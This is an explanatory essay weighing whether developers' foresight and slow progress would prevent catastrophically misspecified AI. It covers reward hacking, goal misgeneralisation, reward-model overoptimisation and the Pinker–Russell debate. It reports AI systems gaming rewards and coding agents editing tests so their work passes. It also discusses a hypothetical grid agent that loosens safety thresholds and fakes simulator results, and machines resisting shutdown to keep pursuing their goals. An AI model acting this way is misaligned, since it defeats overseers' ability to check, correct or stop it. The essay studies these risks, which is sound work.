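# Would developers' foresight and slow progress prevent catastrophically misspecified AI?

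## What is the worry, and why might developers avoid it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misspecified when the goals or values it gets from training differ from the ones its developers intended. Mild misspecification is common and mostly harmless. For example, a game-playing program may find a way to run up the score without really playing the game. Misspecification is catastrophic when the system is so capable that its pursuit of the wrong goal causes global or irreversible harm. No system has yet caused such harm. Researchers use the word *alignment* both for the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and for success at it.

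Experts disagree about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophically misspecified AI. Some hold that competent developers will foresee such a fault, that they have strong reasons not to release a system that has it, and that AI improves in steps small enough to leave time for repairs. Others reply that human values are hard to specify, that dangerous faults may stay hidden, and that competition will push developers to proceed anyway. The worry concerns systems that do harm even though their developers mean well. Deliberate misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, is a separate danger.

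### How training can produce a wrong goal

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than writing rules for the model to follow. They first have it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, adjusting the numbers slightly each time to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but isn't specialized for any particular task. Developers then shape how it responds by having people or other programs score its answers and adjusting the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

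The scoring stage relies on reinforcement learning, which the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training process modifies it to do better next time. The designer does not specify how the system should carry out the task. After enough rounds the system can become very good at it, but no one ever installs a goal. Developers cannot point to a part of the model that holds its goal, the way a thermostat's designer can point to the part that holds the target temperature. They choose a score and a set of practice situations, and the model's goal is whatever tendency the training produces.

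An AI can learn a wrong goal from the score it is trained on. The usual example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*. Human players understand that the object is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing programs. Because of where the targets lay, the program scored higher by ignoring the race. It went in circles and hit the same green blocks over and over, as DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, recounts. Bales and colleagues call this reward misspecification, because the points rewarded the wrong thing. The resulting behaviour, scoring well on the training signal in a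 way the developers did not want, is called reward hacking.

DeepMind also explains why the points encouraged the wrong behavior. Developers often add small rewards on the way to a distant goal, because a learner rewarded only at the finish line may never reach it. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest case, this means that moving from position *s* to position *s′* gives a reward of Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is some fixed measure of progress. A boat then gains by going forward and loses the same amount by drifting back, so a full circle gives no net reward. The green blocks gave points on every pass and never took any away. Both sides of the larger dispute can use this case. Competent people chose a sensible-looking score and got it wrong, but anyone watching the screen could see the fault, and there was a known way to prevent it.

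Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the score contains no mistake. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a failure in which a trained program competently pursues an undesired goal that leads it to do well in training situations but badly in new ones. In one of their experiments, which Bales and colleagues retell, they trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. It kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where shields were a waste of effort. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a similar case. An agent received its reward if and only if it collected a coin, so the goal was correct as stated. But the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which had nearly the same result during training.

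Here *U* is what the developers want, *R* is the reward, and *G* is the goal the finished system actually pursues. In the boat race, *R* departed from *U*, and the program pursued *R*. With the coin, *R* matched *U*, and *G* matched *R* in nearly every training situation but differed from it elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both gaps can occur in one system. Developers can in principle foresee a gap between *U* and *R* by thinking hard about the reward. That won't reveal a gap between *R* and *G*, which can exist even when the reward is right. To find that gap, developers have to identify the kind of situation in which the two differ, or find a way to determine the goal by examining the system itself.

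### When a wrong goal becomes catastrophic

A boat going in circles harms nobody, but Bales and colleagues mention faulty self-driving cars that have killed pedestrians. They distinguish these deaths from catastrophe, by which they mean globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes systems that act incompetently in unfamiliar conditions from systems that act competently there but towards the wrong goal. A delivery robot that stalls in snow is incompetent, and better engineering makes that rarer. The second kind of failure can arise in a system that plans by combining a model of how the world responds to its actions with a model of how good each outcome is. Improving its model of the world helps if that model is poor, but can make things worse if its model of what is good is systematically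 off, because the system then plans more skilfully for the wrong result. The usual remedy for unreliable software, making it better at its job, may do nothing or cause harm in this case.

The other part of the worry is that capable systems would seek power. Bales and colleagues set out the standard argument for this, which rests on the "instrumental convergence" thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A system whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that people could not count on being able to turn off a misbehaving machine, because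 a superintelligent one would have thought of that and taken steps against it. It would have reason to do so even if it did not care about survival for its own sake, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

According to the philosophers' review, such a system might get power through far superior ability at tasks such as persuasion or weapons design, through numbers (since software is easy to copy), or because people who find it useful hand power over voluntarily. The last route requires nothing exotic, since an army that gives an AI system control of its drones has already given it power.

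The review presents these steps as plausible, not proven. One objection it reports is that the argument should consider only the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions and training material will narrow considerably. Another is that people can build advanced AI that does not pursue goals in the relevant sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that complex systems do not have to work for their own survival, since his iPhone does nothing to resist being dropped in a toilet and a bee dies when it stings. That is true, but Russell's claim is conditional. He argues that a machine will avoid being switched off if that would not serve its objective, which is the case for most objectives. The bee is not a counterexample, because its death serves the colony.

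### The case for expecting developers to cope

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues against the fear that an AI system will follow its instructions too literally. In the scenarios he considers, a system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make paper clips turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that humans could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also assume that the machine could be clever enough to rewire brains, yet too dim to understand what a person meant. In Pinker's view, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", rather than an extra feature that engineers might forget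 to add.

Pinker made the same point in a letter that year, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paper clips, just as nobody builds any complex technology to do one thing whatever the consequences: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." He also accused those who spread alarm about AI, including Russell, of a "two-step" in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then say it must have safeguards.

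Pinker argues from history. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value life more highly, governments and engineers used accident statistics to change rules and designs, and Pinker reports that all three death rates have since fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, often by 99. He thinks AI is like any other technology, in that people develop it incrementally, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He also expects change to be gradual because, he argues, a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the speed at which events unfold, and so cannot become all-knowing overnight. His 2019 description of AI systems as idiots savants, confined to problems that need no abstract reasoning, no longer fits current systems, but his argument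 about norms and institutions does not depend on it.

Even a company that cares only about profit has reason to invest in safety, because unleashing a catastrophe would be bad for business, as Bales and colleagues acknowledge in an objection to their own worry. The history of nuclear power gives this objection some support. Russell, who does not accept its conclusion, reports that several European countries abandoned nuclear power or announced plans to after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added net nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate of the period just before Chernobyl. But the nuclear industry already had this motive before the accidents, and it did not prevent them.

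Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a more technical and more cautious case in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). In the classic disaster story, he noted, a system becomes enormously capable before anyone gives it a goal. He pictures a paper-clip manufacturer who finds a superintelligence on his doorstep with a slot for typing in a wish. In machine learning, researchers mostly specify a goal or a way of giving feedback first, and the system then becomes more capable under that feedback. If so, a bad goal ought to cause bad behaviour while the system is still weak, which gives people a chance to notice a real problem early. He saw little reason to expect the massive jumps in ability that would remove this chance.

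Garfinkel also doubted that the subtlety of human preferences must lead to disaster. Engineers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can write down exact rules for either, and he questioned why preferences should be so different. He did not call any of these concerns decisive, noted that he was not a technical researcher, and thought work on AI safety well worth doing. He was criticising the published arguments, of which there were few in 2018.

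Some people who work on the problem directly also expect early notice. Rohin Shah, first author of the goal misgeneralisation paper, said in a 2019 interview that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to this view, reports that he put the chance of things going well by default at 90 per cent. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform the world quickly, accepted in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that his position assumes a clear warning sign before it is too late.

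In 2026 the blogger Nicholas Decker went further than any of them. His *AI Alignment is the Default* responds to *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI available at that point to research alignment, and only then continue. Decker's model is aviation, where nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue brings one down, regulators require inspections for it, and that cause goes away. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations, so progress does not have to wait for a crash. Decker argues that the same methods would keep flying saucers in the air if somebody invented them, so there is no use in working on saucer safety now. He says the online writers who worried about AI in the 2000s identified the basic problem correctly but got the technology completely wrong, since they pictured a discrete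 block of code and not a system that learns.

From this he concludes that alignment research is just capabilities research, a matter of patching particular bugs. "An aligned AI is simply a capable one," he writes, and he sees no difference in kind between training a system to write code and training it not to kill everyone. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He fears people giving such systems terrible orders and the systems carrying them out.

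In a comment on Decker's essay, one reader objected that when developers train a very capable system to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what behaviour they expect to see. The same reader pointed out that *AI 2040* would do its research on real and already powerful systems, so Decker's remark about flying saucers does not apply to it. Another reader argued that the two sides reason in the same way from different premises. Decker thinks that current AI is aligned and that future AI will be much the same but cleverer, so it will be aligned too. His opponents start from the premise that current AI is not aligned and conclude that future AI will not be either. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement more a matter of evidence than it first appears. Decker's case is weakest where he equates alignment with capability. This holds for the stalled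 delivery robot but fails for a system that plans well towards the wrong goal, which is the kind of system the worry is about.

### What Pinker and Russell said to each other

In June 2020 Pinker and Russell discussed this at length on a podcast. The transcript, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), is a good record of how a well-informed opponent responds to the reassuring argument.

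Pinker compared AI to cars, which engineers don't design only to get from A to B as fast as possible; they also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that giving an untested AI system one sketchy goal and control of the planet's infrastructure would be so plainly moronic that engineers need no warning against it. He also used Russell's own remark against him, that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges.

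Russell replied that the number of goals does not matter. However many goals a designer puts in, they add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will not match the human one because the designer will leave things out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be very upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. Formal results show that an optimiser (a system that searches for whatever scores highest) tends to push whatever the list omits to extremes if that helps with what the list contains. On this view, the brakes and the muffler are further entries on the list and do not show that it is complete.

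Pinker returned to the scare stories, which all involve a single goal, and Russell again called this a red herring. Neither changed his position, I think because they were answering different questions. Pinker was talking about what sensible engineers would do, and he fairly pointed out that investors are not funding all-powerful optimisers with orders to cure cancer and the means to kidnap people. Russell was talking about what happens if a machine becomes powerful enough under what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise.

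Disagreement over the meaning of "intelligent" made the debate harder. Pinker's definition includes good sense about side effects, so a super-optimiser with one goal is "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell observed that there is no problem if the word is defined that way, but we then have to ask how to build a system that is intelligent in that sense.

Pinker and Russell came closer to a real argument over testing. Pinker wanted to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell supported testing but doubted how much confidence it could provide. He recalled that Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the circuitry. To test a system that acts in the world, the tester would have to simulate the world and every way the system might use it. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated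 for testers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everybody. That would be a strong reply if the danger required a machine that never errs, but it does not help much against one that is merely better than people at enough things.

Pinker and Russell both cited engineering's safety culture to support their views. Pinker pointed to its results, while Russell pointed to the practice that produces them, in which people identify ways a design could fail and then change the design. Russell had written in 2019 that Pinker's argument therefore misses the point, and that with AI the standard model itself is the failure. In the conversation, he compared the refusal to discuss such failures to the party committee at Chernobyl. Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures and conceded that he may have overestimated the AI community's common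 sense. But he still denied that working engineers need to consider the possibility of AI turning people into unwilling cancer patients.

Russell's best example, Facebook's optimising for clicks, is a mundane one. By his account, he was arguing online with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, who said that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about optimising for clicks, and LeCun answered that Facebook had given that up years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said that it was the incorrect objective. If this is accurate, a sophisticated company did what Pinker says nobody would do, and then, as Pinker would predict, it noticed and stopped. But it noticed after the system had reached an enormous number of people, and it could still stop then because a content-ranking program does not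 resist replacement.

Earlier in the conversation, Russell had said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. People would probably get early warnings, and if they could not work out how to prevent the danger, they would probably restrict further development severely. He said that he and Pinker both forecast a good outcome but disagreed about how to ensure it. So Russell, the best-known critic of the reassuring argument, accepted its careful form as a forecast. But he rejected using that forecast as a reason to stop discussing the danger, since it only comes true if people act on the warnings.

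### Five conditions

Bales and colleagues reply to the incentive argument by noting that good intentions help only against faults that somebody foresees. If misaligned behaviour is hard to anticipate before a system goes into use, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the means to prevent a disaster. Nobody in the debate seriously thinks that developers want a catastrophe, and few think that they are fools. The reply does not refute the reassuring argument, but it shows that the argument depends on whether developers would discover the problem in time, whether they could do something about it, and whether they would all do it.

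The reassuring argument is that if training gives a powerful system the wrong goal, developers will catch and correct the error before it can do global harm. This requires five things to be true.

1. The fault shows early, while the system that has it is still too weak or too confined to cause a catastrophe. Garfinkel's account of machine learning supports this, and so does Shah's expectation that small failures will come before large ones, which people in the field often call warning shots.

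2. Developers recognise the fault. They have to see it for what it is, and not take it for an oddity or for ordinary incompetence that the next version will outgrow. Pinker's confidence in testing and accident statistics belongs here.

3. There is time to fix it. The relevant quantity is warning time, the calendar time between the first clear sign of a fault and the point at which it could be catastrophic. It has to be longer than the repair takes.

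4. The fix holds in stronger systems. Decker assumes this when he says that the methods which keep aeroplanes up will keep flying saucers up as well.

5. Every capable developer holds back until the fix is in place. The incentive argument covers this if each frontier developer, meaning each company that builds systems at or near the highest capability of the day, sees the danger to itself and acts on it. Decker is less sure of it than his title suggests. He opposes a slowdown partly because it would let less careful companies catch up, and he would prefer a monopoly.

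The argument needs all five conditions to hold. An early sign is no use if developers misread it, and a good repair at one company does not stop a rival that has not made it. Even if each condition is likely, all five together can be a good deal less likely. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent, since a company careful enough to recognise a fault is also more likely to wait. A failed condition need not lead to catastrophe, because training may never produce a dangerous goal, which is what Decker mainly believes. The five conditions are what has to go right if it does. The following sections cover why training would be likely to produce a wrong goal at all, and then whether each condition is likely to hold.

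## Why is it hard to specify what people value?

People care about many things at once, and a system that optimises hard for most of them may sacrifice the rest. This is a long-standing reason to expect training to give a powerful system a wrong goal. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, called human value fragile for this reason. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the wish for variety might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. Almost nobody would want that future, even though nothing in it would be painful or cruel.

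Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than the uncontroversial view that some omissions matter. It implies that a small error in the objective can ruin the outcome, and that the damage grows as the system gets better at optimising. Researchers have since modelled the claim mathematically and tested parts of it experimentally.

### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a designer who cannot list everything people care about. The world has several attributes that people want more of, but the robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The robot then improves the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

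Their example is a company that ranks posts for its users. Total value to the company is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

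Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the ranking program raises the first pair at the expense of the second, the total also rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. Nothing makes the program stop there, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total has dropped to 14.1. Anyone who checked the results halfway through would have concluded that the system was working.

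Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with sensitivity, the extra value people get from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources this takes: (∂*U*/∂*s*) / (∂*C*/∂*s*), where *U* is total value, *C* is resource use and *s* is the amount of the attribute. A swap helps people when the attribute that rises has a higher sensitivity than the one that falls. An attribute's sensitivity drops as the attribute grows if each addition brings less value or takes more resources, so swaps that help at first eventually hurt.

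They prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. They also prove that, under two conditions, this pushes total value below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some neglected attribute must be able to fall so low that its loss outweighs every gain. In the ranking example, the neglected attribute cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. If the neglected attribute is human survival, the damage can be much greater.

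The same paper partly supports the reassuring argument. The designer could require the robot to leave unmentioned attributes as they are, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. Or the designer could regularly revise the proxy, each time naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision gives steady improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources, does not change the world too quickly for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. So in their model, attentive developers and gradual change do prevent the disaster, which arises when the objective is never revised.

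### Getting the balance wrong

An obvious response is to name every attribute people care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examined this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their models, the agent's objective rises with everything people care about but trades one thing against another at the wrong rate. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget, with accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals.

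The original example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. The restaurant can serve up to 100 meals a night, and satisfaction, scored out of 10, falls as the budget is spread over more meals. With *m* meals, satisfaction is *s* = 10 − *m*²/1000. The owner thinks a point of satisfaction is worth 20 meals, so they value a night at *m* + 20*s*. The agent maximises *m* + *ws*, where *w* is the number of meals it learned in training to treat as equal to a point of satisfaction. For any *w* of 5 or more, its best choice is *m* = 500/*w*.

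| Worth of one point of satisfaction in the agent's objective | Meals served | Satisfaction | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meals (correct) | 25 | 9.4 | 212.5 |
| 10 meals | 50 | 7.5 | 200 |
| 5 meals | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nothing (left out) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The owner loses about 6 per cent if the rate is wrong by a factor of two, but more than half if it is wrong by a factor of four, which is as bad as leaving satisfaction out altogether. So small errors in the balance can do little harm, at least when the frontier of possible outcomes curves as it does here, but the harm can grow faster than the error.

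Cross and colleagues prove a general version. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible outcomes are bounded, some agent of this kind will reduce human value to a given level if and only if some efficient outcome is worth that little to people. In the restaurant, the worst efficient outcome is 100 dreadful dinners, worth 100 to the owner, so no wrong rate can leave the owner with less than that. How reassuring this is in the real world depends on how bad the worst efficient outcome is.

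In their other two models, training makes the agent's valuation agree with the human one almost everywhere. For example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People score them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which two trains collide, 0. The agent's scores are identical except that it gives the collision 1.0, so it brings about the collision. If the number of outcomes is finite and people consider none of them perfect, any test that allows even one disagreement will pass some agent like this. A test can allow more disagreements if people regard many outcomes as perfect, because a catastrophic agent then has to be wrong about all of those as well as about a terrible one. If the outcomes form a continuous range, no test is strict enough, because an agent's valuation can match the human one except for a spike at the worst outcome, so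 narrow that the test almost never lands on it.

These results show that some catastrophic objectives would pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked objective is not a natural one, and they expect that most natural objectives that pass a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need to know which goals training tends to favour, perhaps simple ones, and their model does not include this. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that any objective that passes the test is safe, but the reassuring argument does not depend on such a guarantee. The theorems would matter more if optimisation tended to find the places where a proxy is wrong.

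### How far developers can push a learned score

There is good evidence of this tendency. Developers commonly train language models using a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both the small and large reward models.

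They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far the optimised system had moved from its starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and defined *d* as its square root. The gold score then followed two simple formulas:

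- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α governs the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, again as sample numbers, the peak comes at *d* = 2, with a gain of 1, or one standard deviation of the gold scores. By the formula for KL divergence in best-of-*n*, that corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 reduces the gain to 0.75. Choosing among 24 million reduces it to zero, no better than taking the first answer, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

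For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at the distance *d* where log *d* = α/β − 1, and its value there is β times *d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7 and falls to zero by *d* = 7.4. Larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a *d* of about 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. A better proxy lets developers optimize further and gain more, but the gain still falls once they pass the peak.

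Gao and colleagues attribute the turn mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They chose the form of their best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

Two of their findings are reassuring. A language model five times larger than another did not over-optimise more, although they compared only two sizes. They also calculated what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh human feedback along the way. In the example above, the gain has fallen to zero at *d* = 7.4. If developers cover that distance in two stages, with a new reward model for the second, the formula gives a gain of about 2.6. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the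 distances add up, and they tested neither assumption. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could. The experiment also did not cover the gap between what people choose and what they intend.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to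 a million raises the peak by about 41 per cent. They also found that the safe distance grows with the logarithm of the data, so developers who push further than that risk losing what they gained.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) as the judge, smaller ones as proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, against 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to the data. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They used simulated preferences and chose among answers that a fixed model had already written, so they have not tested the law with human judges or actual training.

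A disappointing answer from a chatbot is far from a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to explain how a misspecified objective could lead to one when it rewards outcomes and leaves the method to the system. They point out that an untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to achieve it. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded partly for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

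Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. In simplified form, it is

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, ε)

where *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, *v* is the lowest acceptable value, ε is roughly what people would get from a capable agent with an arbitrary objective, and *D* measures how different *v* and ε are. If *v* is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the text of a short novel, and well within what developers can supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suppose that safe outcomes are incomparably rarer. In their estimate, describing one safe outcome could take terabytes, and a workable plan would need millions or billions of them.

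The theorem also assumes that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and argue that a restricted form of generalisation would not help much, but they leave a fuller treatment to future work. People's preferences do not seem to work that way. Someone who learns that a town's residents dislike being flooded can guess how they feel about most other floods. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that with any amount of information, however small, some objective will leave people better off than they started if the system does not optimise it too hard.

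### Do language models already know what people value?

Language models are good at generalising from one flood to the next. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that this largely removes a difficulty that had worried earlier writers, which was how to give a machine a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. By then, a person could describe a plan to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, ask whether it was acceptable, and usually get a sensible answer without first listing the relevant attributes. A current model can recognise that a restaurant serving 100 dreadful dinners has failed and that a boat going in circles is not racing.

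The usual reply is that a system can understand people's values without acting on them, just as a con artist understands his victim's wishes without serving them. Yudkowsky and others who share his view say that they never doubted an advanced system would understand people, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue what people want. Barnett's argument and this reply can both be right because, in the terms of the previous section, his argument concerns the gap between *U*, what developers want, and *R*, the reward, while the reply concerns the gap between *R* and *G*, the goal that the finished system pursues.

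Barnett's claim holds up well for ordinary cases, but optimisation moves beyond them. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied were language models with an added output for the score, so a modern model asked to judge an outcome is a much improved version of the same kind of proxy. Their results on reward model size suggest that the improvement is real and that developers can optimise further before true reward falls. But agreement with people about a thousand typical plans shows only that a judge is accurate on typical plans, and a strong optimiser will look for the plan that the judge overrates most. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the related point that abler models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy without deliberate deception. Human judges have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if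 it were grasping a ball.

The reply can also understate how much understanding affects behaviour. In ordinary use, today's assistants mostly do what people mean, and they rarely take instructions as literally as the AI in the paper-clip stories. Training has evidently connected much of their understanding to their actions, but not all of it. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work. A system able to do that can presumably also say, if asked, that its user wanted working software.

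The order of events also supports Barnett, and it is the reverse of the order in the classic story that Garfinkel criticised. AI systems came to understand human values fairly well while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers can use that understanding. For example, they can have one model review another's plans and flag those that people would object to. This does not prove that the reviewed model shares the reviewer's values, but it does make a wrong goal easier to recognise.

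### Writing the values down

If models understand ordinary language this well, developers can state values in prose. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and the developers train a reward model on these choices in place of many human judgements. Anthropic published Claude's principles in 2023 and replaced them in January 2026 with a much longer document.

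A language model that reads "be considerate" can fill in much of what the text leaves out, which weakens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that anything the designer does not mention gets no weight. But training with a constitution still ends in a learned score, and Marklund and colleagues list a constitution as another way of building a proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* notes that naming honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives does not solve the underlying problem of making success on a measurable proxy carry over to what people intended.

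Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, can be enough for highly capable and autonomous systems. He combines three philosophical problems. The first is David Hume's point that facts alone do not establish what ought to be. The record of a person's choice between two answers looks the same whether the person was expressing a moral conviction, following a whim or misreading the question. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that important values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. An instruction to be both helpful and harmless does not settle conflicts between the two, so the system still has to decide each case. The third is that a capable system changes the world for which people wrote the rules. A rule requiring transparency once meant that a system should explain itself clearly.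 When a system can produce clear explanations that do not match its actual processing, the rule no longer settles which kind of transparency people want.

According to Spizzirri, the known remedies undermine one another. More data about choices might help with Hume's problem, but the data will contain the conflicts Berlin described. Giving the system several separate objectives might respect those conflicts, but the meaning of each objective shifts as the system changes its surroundings. He does not claim to prove that no fixed specification could work.

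His first two problems show that a text cannot remove the need for judgement, which is also true of laws and instructions to employees. They do not show that the judgement will go catastrophically wrong. Where values conflict and no answer is uniquely right, several answers may be acceptable, and the railway model suggests that a system's errors are less dangerous when more outcomes are acceptable. The changing world is a harder problem because the problem grows with capability and more data from the old world will not solve it.

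Spizzirri attributes the difficulty to what he calls closure, the point at which a specification stops being revised in light of what it governs. He accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. His view is close to that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who got a bad result with a fixed objective and a good one when people kept updating it. Anthropic's replacement of its constitution is a modest example of such updating. But between revisions a model keeps whatever values its last training gave it, and revision works only if the system does not obstruct it.

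### What has become easier

Telling a machine what people want in familiar situations has become much easier. In 2009 it was reasonable to wonder how anyone could state the goal. Developers can now state it in ordinary English and expect a model to interpret it much as a thoughtful reader would, so a disaster caused by a model reading an instruction too literally is less likely than it once seemed.

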